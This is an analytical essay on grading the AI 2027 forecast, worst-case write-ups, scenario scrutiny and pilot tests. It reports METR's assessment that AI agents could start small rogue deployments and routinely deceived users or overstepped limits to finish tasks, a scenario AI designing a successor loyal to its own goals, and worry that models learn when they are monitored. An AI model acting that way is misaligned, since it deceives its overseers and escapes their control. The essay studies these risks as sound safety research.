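The first three rows contain 27 predictions, or 51% of the total. They make up 87% of the rest if we leave out the 22 predictions graded "emerging" or "not yet testable", and 61% if we leave out only those "not yet testable". Confirmed predictions alone make up 26% of the total.

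The "emerging" category may hide late predictions. According to the tracker, most of the capability predictions are running late, yet only four predictions in the whole list are marked "behind". Either the list contains few capability predictions, or some of the late ones are labelled "emerging". If every prediction had a deadline, none could be labelled "emerging" after its date had passed.

Even with the 87%, we can't tell whether the scenario was impressive. Some of its predictions were easy, and nobody recorded how many of the 53 a well-informed person would have gotten right by assuming existing trends would continue.

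### Authors as their own graders

When the scenario's writers grade it themselves, they know best what they meant, but they also have a stake in the result. In February they didn't obviously favor themselves, since they gave more weight to the average that made the scenario look less accurate.

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and found that progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But it had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the SWE-bench miss no longer counted. Dropping them is reasonable for estimating how fast AI is moving now, because old benchmarks are little help with that. It is a bad way to track the scenario's accuracy, because the record should include every miss. The rise from 65% also reflects both faster progress and the changed list of predictions.

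The biggest numerical error in August was in the prediction of public attention to AI. The authors wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter on a forum copy, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), trusted the survey more because the authors mostly hear from people already interested in AI. Kokotajlo conceded that people who knew nothing else should trust the chosen survey over his impression. He also suggested that public attention shouldn't have counted toward the pace, since AI doesn't improve faster when people notice it. He's probably right about the pace, but a grade for the scenario should still include the prediction.

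Verbal verdicts give a grader even more freedom. In the scenario, China's best models are about six months behind the leading American ones. The blog version of the August update puts the real gap at about seven months, and the forum copy puts it at about four, yet both call the prediction "basically right". A one-month tolerance set beforehand would have passed the seven-month figure and failed the four-month one. The verdict on the story's mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects, was a harsher "more of a miss".

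Authors can reduce suspicion about their grading by publishing scores under more than one rule. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It reports a success rate of 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count as half a hit.

### A late surprise

In November 2026, AI's effect on the speed of AI progress moved ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which was five months ahead of the scenario.

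The scenario did better here than the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the same team, AI Futures Project, had built to improve on it. The new model forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Less than three months before the November update, even the version with the most aggressive settings put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%.

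This success depends on one estimate for one company. At the low end of METR's range, AI would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.2, and the five-month lead would probably disappear. Still, it shows the danger of stretching a whole scenario by one constant. Someone who had slowed every prediction to match February's 65% would have been badly surprised by November.

The grading has had little influence on the authors' forecasts. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, accounting for the scenario's pace moved his forecast by one month. After METR's report, the whole team expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of that somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

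### The missing rival

Nobody has scored a rival scenario on the same questions. *AI 2027* announced a plan to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, but an alternative helps with grading only if it gives numbers for the same measures and dates. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, offered a possible rival from the start, because it expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. If it had also said what this implied for benchmarks and revenue in 2025, we could now compare its numbers with those in *AI 2027*.

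The closest thing to a competing forecast is a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the results. Most respondents with AI experience were fairly junior, and three-quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
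| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

*AI 2027* appears more accurate than the survey on revenue. Its figure for the leading company was about 10% too low, while the survey's median for three companies was 47% too low. Newer data may explain part of that difference, because the scenario came out in April 2025 and the survey gave respondents a starting figure that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Both overestimated SWE-bench scores and public interest in AI, so those misses don't show which forecast was better.

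The survey also suggests that these questions can't settle the larger dispute over timelines. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as respondents who expected such machines later. According to Epoch AI, Lifland has short timelines and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has long ones partly because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean.

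*Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, also predicts general AI by 2027. In a mid-2026 scorecard of eight of its claims, three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. The success rate is 38% if the four undecided claims are counted and 75% if they are left out.

The scorecard marked one claim wrong, Aschenbrenner's prediction that open-source models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods. By mid-2026, open models from China were about three to six months behind. A defender could say that Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, and they have. The grader chose the broader reading because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on it, and stated beforehand what evidence would change each verdict. This choice of reading is better than grading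 whatever the author can still defend, because it tests the prediction as support for the advice.

The two forecasts differed enough on the gap with China to compare their accuracy, and *AI 2027* did better. It also had ten more months of evidence, including the rise of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### From capability to misalignment

*AI 2027* combines a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a theory of what it will want. A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that the scenario is "really two stories", a fairly ordinary one up to early 2027 followed by a huge leap, and that the first doesn't imply the second. A forecaster who expects equally rapid progress but thinks developers will keep control would have predicted the same revenue and test scores, so getting those right doesn't favor either view.

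Capability forecasts can still change the estimated risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives superhuman AI by 2030 a 30% chance, and a takeover a 20% chance if it arrives, so the chance of both is 6%. If accurate capability forecasts lead them to raise the 30% to 60%, the combined chance doubles to 12%, even though they have no new evidence for the 20%.

The November evidence has the same limit even apart from misalignment. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, greatly shortened his timelines for automating AI research, but became only moderately more confident that automation would set off accelerating progress to superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report provides no evidence about the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. Skeptics think this step will be slow because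 it needs data from other fields, and METR didn't study it.

The scenario's claims about alignment in 2025 were mostly safe. In it, developers train models on a written specification, and nobody knows how deeply the models have absorbed it. The authors admit that this was already true when they published and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". Their riskier prediction was that real use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. They list the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" as a potential counterexample, but can't say how far it counts, because users had prompted some of the behavior. If it counts, the scenario was too optimistic on this point.

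According to the tracker, risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws by itself. In the scenario, a model called Agent-2 does this in early 2027, about a year later than it really happened.

Finding security flaws is itself a capability. In the survey, hacking performance exceeded the median forecast by 20 points, while SWE-bench scores fell seven points short, so capabilities arrived in a different order than expected. This counts against any framework that treats general coding scores as an early warning of dangerous hacking. A company that waited for the SWE-bench target before preparing for such attacks would have prepared too late. In terms of means, motive and opportunity, the means came early, but finding flaws at testers' request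 is not evidence of a model's motives.

To test the misalignment theory, a grader has to score its predictions separately. In the scenario, researchers find evidence in autumn 2027 that the leading AI is working against them. Someone who expects capable but controllable AI should think this much less likely than someone who accepts the theory does, and both could still write down their probabilities before 2027 begins.

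## Detailed worst-case write-ups

A *worst-case write-up* is a detailed, step-by-step account of how a severe failure could happen, written to test a framework or a plan. Its author doesn't claim that the events are likely, so checking it against later events, as people have done with *AI 2027*, would tell us little. It is more useful to check whether each step leads to the next and whether the framework can account for them.

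### Assuming the worst without predicting it

Suppose a company plans to let an AI agent run a warehouse. A forecaster might put the chance of a serious accident in the first year at 3%. A most-likely scenario would describe an ordinary year in which the agent loses some pallets. A worst-case write-up would describe the accident, including why the forklifts kept moving after someone pressed the emergency stop.

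A *premortem* is closer to a worst-case write-up. As Klein (2007) describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem*, a team imagines at the start of a project that the project has already failed, and asks what went wrong. According to Collins's *The premortem*, the members write down their reasons separately, including any they would normally be too polite to mention, then read them out in turn. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. A premortem produces many short reasons, while a worst-case write-up works through one failure in enough detail for a critic to check every step. A team could use a premortem to choose which failure to write up.

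An engineer can design a bridge to carry a queue of fully loaded trucks without predicting that such a queue will form. Designing for the queue avoids the need to estimate how often it will occur, and makes sense if the extra steel is cheap compared with a collapse. Similarly, the warehouse company can keep the emergency stop out of the agent's reach on the assumption that the agent would disable it, without believing that the agent would do so.

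Such an assumption is a mistake in decisions that depend on likelihood. If an accident would cost $10 million and has a 1% chance of happening, preventing it is worth about $100,000. Someone who treats the accident as certain would pay up to $10 million. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) give a real case in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper. Under the "one percent doctrine", American officials were to treat a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty, which Montgomery and Nelson blame for the hypervigilance about Iraq's weapons programs.

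### Filling in every step

Each step of a write-up needs an actor, the capability and incentive for that actor to take the step, and a reason nobody stops it. For example, "The AI gains control of the power grid" is incomplete because it leaves out who gave the AI access.

If nobody can fill in a step, the framework may rely on a causal link that doesn't exist. For example, a writer who couldn't explain how an AI would go from Meta's hacking exercises to taking over a defended corporate network would have a reason to doubt that link. But the writer might know too little about networks, so an expert should try to fill in the step before anyone treats the gap as a flaw in the framework.

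A completed story can also count against a framework if serious harm occurs in it without a condition that is necessary under the framework. In an invented example for means, motive and opportunity, a distributor uses two AI agents to supply insulin to pharmacies. One forecasts each week's sales and the other orders stock. The developers trained the forecasting agent by rewarding it when sales matched its forecast.

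| Step | Actor and capability | Incentive | Why nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts fall below real demand | The forecasting agent, which can only write forecasts | Pharmacies can't sell insulin they don't have, so a low forecast comes true | Managers see nearly perfect accuracy |
| Orders shrink | The ordering agent, which can buy stock | Its instructions are to match the forecast | Each cut is too small to need a manager's approval |
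| Pharmacies stay empty over a long weekend | Pharmacists, who can phone another distributor | They have every reason to phone | ? |

The third row fails because a pharmacist with an empty shelf will call another distributor, so the shortage is only an inconvenience. The author could fix this by supposing that all the distributors in the region use the same forecasting product and run short together. Somebody can check whether they do, and if they use different products, this route to disaster is much less credible.

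Suppose they do share the product, and patients go without insulin. The forecasting agent gained from shortages, which gave it something like a motive, but it had no access to the stock. The ordering agent had the means and opportunity to cause harm but no motive. A reviewer who assessed each agent separately could have approved both.

The framework doesn't specify whether a single agent must meet all three conditions or several agents can meet them jointly. If a single agent must meet them all, the story is a counterexample to the necessity claim. If several agents can meet them jointly, the story doesn't refute the claim, but reviewers have to examine combinations of agents, and a company with ten agents has 45 pairs. A defender could also broaden "means" to include influence over other agents, but then nearly every agent would have means.

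This invented story exposes an ambiguity without anyone having to wait for an accident. It also suggests an experiment to test whether an agent trained this way really learns to forecast low. Because the story is invented, it can't refute a claim about what actually happens.

### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies a similar test to policy proposals. The person making the proposal tries to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, rather than one that describes a failure. While writing, they keep asking "what happens next?" and "is the world in equilibrium?", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The second question helps the writer notice things like the pharmacist's phone call.

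Some proposals turn out to have almost no content. Someone can call for "democratic, multinational development" of artificial general intelligence with no idea what it would involve. Others rest on a poor analogy. Retraining helped workers replaced by earlier machines, but it may not help if AI can also do the new jobs. Some proposals set a goal whose consequences nobody has thought through, such as beating China to general AI by a year without any plan for that year. Others depend on countries keeping an agreement they have strong reasons to break.

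The group found an inconsistency in its own work this way. In a scenario about how the US government should act, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had superhuman coders. A robust agreement would need technology for verifying compliance, and much of that technology didn't exist. The group revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash program to develop it, and also changed which policies it thought most urgent in the present. This is some evidence that the method is useful, though it doesn't show that the revised plan would work.

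A proposal may also miss the main problem. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company must decide whether to keep using a possibly misaligned AI while a Chinese rival is two months behind. Making companies legally liable for harm does little to help at that point. The AI Futures Project accepts that liability might still help with part of the problem. It suggests that supporters write a scenario in which liability matters, then ask how much that scenario differs from the future they consider most likely.

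Failing this test should be stronger evidence than passing it, since a good writer can make many bad ideas look workable. Suppose that 95% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones would pass (the numbers are invented). A pass would multiply the odds that a proposal is good by only about 1.6, while a failure would divide them by eight. The group compares passing to submitting a blueprint with a construction bid, which is reasonable to require but not enough to justify awarding the contract.

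The group admits four drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which parts its author is confident about or which ones matter. Scenarios take longer to read than a list of principles. Writing one can make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped. The group thinks the biggest risk may be *anchoring*, which here means planning too much around one future that is unlikely even if it is the author's best guess. Its remedy is to write several scenarios and prefer policies that work in most of them.

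One reader of the post objected to the equilibrium question because leaders sometimes act out of ego or on a whim. The group answers in a footnote that actors may well fail to follow their interests, but the scenario should then include the reason. That seems right for testing a plan, since a plan that works only if a rival makes a mistake should include that assumption.

### Separate writers and underwriters

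A finished write-up doesn't show how likely the failure is, and its author is badly placed to judge. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes having someone else estimate the likelihood. The proposal builds on an exercise in which a US terrorism insurance program asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one example, a car bomb explodes in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive cesium about ten kilometers downwind. The program gives insurers the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of explosive.

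In the version for AI, one group writes a catastrophe narrative. A separate group of underwriters, people who price risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine these figures with estimates for past disasters, then commission the next narrative. The scheme has three groups of catastrophes: those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Each round is meant to move a catastrophe from the third group to the second.

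The mathematics comes from insurance. Disasters arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss Z, which averages ξ. If N(t) disasters happen in t years, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

and the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. (The full model also has a gradual component, which the exercise ignores.) If the underwriters expect an event once in 50 years with an average loss of $5 billion, λ is 0.02 and the expected loss is $100 million a year.

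An event that happened twice a year and cost $50 million each time would have the same expected loss but be much easier to budget for. If every loss is the same size, yearly losses have a standard deviation of about $71 million for the frequent event and $707 million for the rare one. The model therefore also includes the variance of yearly losses, which is λ × (σ² + ξ²), where σ² is the variance of a single loss.

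An analyst who relies on history might still think of the imagined event, with probability π. On average, this analyst's estimate differs from the underwriters' figure by (π − 1) × λ × ξ. If π is 0.3, the estimate leaves out an average of $70 million of the $100 million.

This result measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' figures, not the true expected loss, so it doesn't show that the process is accurate. If the underwriters had set the rate ten times too high, the true expected loss would be $10 million a year, and the analyst's $30 million would be the better estimate. Carpenter and colleagues consider the possibility that underwriters are overanxious and that their figures could lead a regulator to restrict AI without good reason. They also write that the best way to find out whether the process is worthless is to try it.

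Underwriters also have to decide which event they are pricing. A bomb on that exact Atlanta corner at that exact hour has practically no chance of happening, so they need a wider class of events, such as a radioactive bomb in any large American city. If the classes for two narratives overlap, adding up their expected losses counts some disasters twice.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the groups apart so that the underwriters can treat a story skeptically and give it a low probability. That would be hard for someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe plausible. In the model, separation corrects exaggerated stories only if the underwriters lower their estimates enough as the imagined disaster gets bigger. Doing so takes skill, and they have little experience to learn from. The underwriters also have to read the story, which may distort their judgment.

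### Why a detailed story feels likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. In another group, 56% made it when choosing which statement to bet on. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it when rating each statement on a scale.

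Professional analysts made this mistake too. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of that suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that, because each group saw only one version, the first group can't have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

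Another experiment is especially relevant to means, motive and opportunity. Students read about a Mr. P., a mild-mannered businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked several possible conclusions of a police investigation by likelihood. 23% ranked "he killed an employee" above "he is a drug addict", but the share rose to 50% when the first conclusion was "he killed an employee to stop him talking to the police". The motive made the murder more believable, even though a murder with a specific motive is less probable than a murder for any reason. A good worst-case write-up gives an incentive for every step, so it probably has the same effect on its readers at each one.

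Each step added to a scenario makes it less likely as a whole. If eight steps each have an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a 17% chance. A reader who finds every step plausible can easily conclude that the ending is probable.

People who worry about AI can reply that a disaster doesn't have to follow one particular story. Ten independent paths with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one of them happens. A path that needs eight steps, each with about a 61% chance, has roughly a 2% chance overall. Tversky and Kahneman support part of this reply. They warn that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, they favor outcomes that need a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Readers may therefore overestimate the chance of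 the disaster they have just read about and underestimate the chance of disaster in general.

The combined chance of disaster depends on whether the paths are independent. Suppose all ten begin with the same event, such as a developer losing track of a model, and that event has a 10% chance of happening. If each path then has a 20% chance of running to the end, each still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance of at least one disaster is 9% instead of 18%. Preventing that one event would also block all ten paths. The combined chance also depends on the 2% estimate for each path. Anyone can invent more paths, and people may be reluctant to write down a number as low as 0.02%. Ten paths at that level add up to only 0.2%.

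Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but that relying mainly on them to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading. Someone running the process that Carpenter and colleagues propose could check for this by giving half of the underwriters the full narrative and the other half only its outcome. If the first half think the outcome is more likely, the story may be making them overestimate it, though they may also have learned of a real way it could happen that they hadn't thought of. Asking how many of 1,000 similar years would include the event should also help, because people commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when they think in frequencies.

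### What worst cases do to planners

The evidence that imagining failure improves a plan is weaker than the technique's popularity suggests. According to Klein, a 1989 study found that imagining an event has already happened increases people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins checked the study and found that participants produced about 30% more reasons, but that nobody had assessed whether the reasons were any good.

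Collins also describes two later experiments. The first, in 2010, had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident. The second, in 2016, had 101 experienced program managers and engineers work in small teams on a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior faculty judged that the teams using premortems identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the teams that brainstormed.

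The 2016 experiment is better evidence because its plan came from a real project. The panel could compare the teams' lists with serious problems that the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams identified more of them. But the experiment covers only one project, and torpedo fuses may be easier to reason about than AI systems that nobody has built.

A worst case that catches planners' attention can also make their decisions worse. Montgomery and Nelson report that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for such an attack helped put nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefense after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. Montgomery and Nelson also complain that the story of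 an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips distracts people from dangers they consider more likely, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power.

They still want planners to use worst cases. They praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals couldn't handle a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. These lessons applied to many possible epidemics, even though the attack was fictional. They also recommend that experts write several scenarios, including commonplace ones.

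Each safeguard suggested by a write-up should also be checked against other failures. After reading the insulin story, the distributor might require a manager to approve every change in an order. That would prevent the shortage in the story, but it could cause another one if demand jumped on a Sunday and no manager was working.

They also recommended that authors make only a "minimal rewrite of the future" and avoid assuming major breakthroughs, including machine-learning methods that didn't yet exist. This advice has held up less well, because an author who followed it closely in 2020 would probably have left out an AI as good at finding security flaws as Claude Mythos Preview. It would be better to allow such assumptions but state them openly, so readers can see which steps depend on them.

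### Whether to publish

Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes many stories about AIs turning against people. If models learn how an AI behaves from such stories, publishing a worst-case write-up could slightly encourage the failure it describes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on at least 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The versions differed only in their training text about AI.

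The team then gave the models thousands of short situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. One situation comes from a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI designs its successor. The model has to choose whether to make the successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The team had written its extra training documents to match some of the situations and had held out the rest.

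| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |

The evidence that bad examples make models worse is weak. The extra documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate of choosing the misaligned option from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and did not raise it on the others. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The good examples had a much larger effect, which also appeared on the held-out questions.

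All four versions then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the version with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version with bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, possibly because a model that has seen bad behavior is easier to train out of it. When the researchers added bad examples only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted through the further training.

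Tice and colleagues used small models that are far less capable than the best ones, and they had the resources for only one training run of each version. They also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. A model's choice between two written options may not predict what it would do as an agent.

A single write-up probably makes no measurable difference. The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text, or 5.5 billion tokens, which is almost 700,000 write-ups of 8,000 tokens each. Online discussion of AI as a whole may matter more, since removing most of it lowered the rate from 45% to 31%. But the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from removing the worst cases. Adding examples of AIs that behave well worked far better than removing text, which suggests that authors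 who worry about this effect would do more good by writing such examples than by withholding their write-ups.

Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it. A write-up could include a similar passage showing where the agent could have chosen differently and what would have happened then. Nobody has tested whether training on such passages changes a model, but they would help human readers. Carpenter and colleagues want narratives to include at least one point where someone could have prevented the disaster, because that shows people where to intervene.

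The case for withholding particular details is stronger. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because these could help a model work out when it is being watched. Carpenter and colleagues note that criminals could learn from catastrophe narratives, and that a misaligned AI might prefer harms nobody has imagined, so some narratives should stay private. But a private write-up has fewer critics, so its author might not hear from a pharmacist who knows she could phone another distributor. An author can often publish the actors, incentives and failed safeguards, and show weapon recipes or monitoring system designs only to reviewers who need them.

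## Small pilot tests

A *pilot test* is a small trial done before anyone relies on a framework, such as training a forecasting agent like the one in the insulin story to see whether it learns to forecast low. A *procedure pilot* checks whether different people can apply the framework to the same case and reach the same answer. A *link pilot* creates the conditions for one causal step and checks whether the step happens.

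A framework can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Reviewers might always agree on whether an agent had means, motive and opportunity, even if those conditions had little to do with harm. Or the conditions might lead to harm, but reviewers might not recognize them reliably enough to prevent it.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters read reports of 50 incidents involving AI agents and independently decide whether the agent in each incident had a motive. They agree on 40.

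| | Rater B finds a motive | Rater B finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A finds a motive | 20 | 5 |
| Rater A finds none | 5 | 20 |

Agreement of 80% sounds good, but each rater finds a motive in half of the incidents, so two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

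A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Now suppose each rater finds a motive in 45 of the 50 incidents, and they again agree on 40. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is −0.11. Each rater found five incidents without a motive, but no incident was in both sets. Only an incident without a motive could refute the claim that serious harm requires one, so these raters couldn't tell whether the claim had been refuted.

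Fifty incidents also give only a rough estimate of agreement. For the first pair of raters, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.38 to 0.82, and 200 incidents would narrow it to about 0.49 to 0.71. Raters are also less likely to agree on every condition when they judge several. If they agree 80% of the time on each of means, motive and opportunity, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three in 51% of incidents.

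Raters can disagree because a definition is unclear or because the incident report leaves out information they need. In the earlier example of an agent that misreads an instruction and wipes a hospital's records, one rater might find no motive while another decides that the agent's motive was to finish its task. A clearer definition of motive would help here, but not if the report leaves out the agent's reasoning, because both raters would then be guessing. To tell which problem they have, each rater can mark the sentence in the report that decided their rating. The definition needs to be clearer if raters mark the same sentence and still disagree, and the report needs more detail if they can't find a sentence to mark.

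Low agreement means that nobody can test the framework's causal claims yet, because one person will count an incident as a confirmation and another will count it as a counterexample. The claims could still be true. High agreement is most informative when the raters know the framework only from the written document, because two of its authors might agree based on conversations that other users haven't heard.

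### METR's pilot of means, motive and opportunity

The largest trial of this procedure so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026). It assessed whether AI agents working inside AI companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026.

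Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what non-public information to disclose, and then wrote the public report. It organized the evidence into six key facts under the headings of means, motive and opportunity.

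METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) adds that the agents couldn't have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The pilot showed that the procedure is feasible. Four competitors gave an outsider access to their systems, and the three headings were enough to organize the evidence into a judgment about whole companies. METR thinks assessing a company periodically is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its release. But only one team applied the framework, so we don't know whether a second team with the same evidence would have reached the same conclusion.

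Two teams would probably disagree most about motive. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. Another team could accept both findings and still deny that the agents had a motive to start a rogue deployment, because cutting corners on a task is different from wanting to run unsupervised.

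People who use the framework also disagree about what counts as evidence. Huang and colleagues calculate a model's motive score from test tasks, while METR gave little weight to such benchmarks and relied more on real incidents and the incentives that training creates. The two methods could rank the same models differently. A pilot test could check this with fairly little effort by applying both to the same five or six models.

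A second team could also rescore the incidents. METR charted each one by how deceptive the agent was and how far it "knowingly" went beyond what the user intended, and raters may well disagree about what an agent knew.

By METR's own account, the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". The companies couldn't veto the public report, but the process gave them other kinds of influence:

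- A company could leave without anyone announcing it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
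- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The right to leave silently matters most for validation, because a company with bad results has the strongest reason to leave and readers can't tell whether one did. The pilot also made no comparisons, so it didn't test whether the framework can identify the riskier of two companies.

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. A search of METR's home page and the news on December 5, 2026 found no repeat, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because the home page doesn't list the first report either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the November study behind the "late surprise" in the grading of *AI 2027*, covers one company and a different question.

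That study does show how hard it would be for outsiders to check such a judgment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be especially valuable here, but readers can't give one. Getting one would require two teams to see the evidence under the same confidentiality agreement and write down their conclusions before comparing them.

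A repeat of the Frontier Risk Report could also test a prediction. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months". If the same team makes the second assessment, it will be judging its own forecast. New judges could instead assess the evidence from both periods with dates and model names removed. They would also need a common scale, such as how many hours a rogue deployment would survive once the company started looking for it.

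In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A small pilot of an audit procedure is a low-effort way to find out which claims are precise enough to audit.

### Planting errors for a reviewer to find

Many frameworks rely on an expert to review the reasoning. One way to test this review is to insert errors on purpose and count how many the expert catches. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small scale in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, using a scenario about a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Their method breaks a scenario into steps and gives each step a probability with a written rationale.

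The team changed three of twelve probabilities and rewrote their rationales to match, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. It warned him that the scenario might contain falsified values, but told him nothing else about them.

| Step | Original estimate | Altered estimate | Expert's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
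| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting the victim's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle for the attacker |

All three comments pointed back toward the original estimates. Murray and colleagues concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity.

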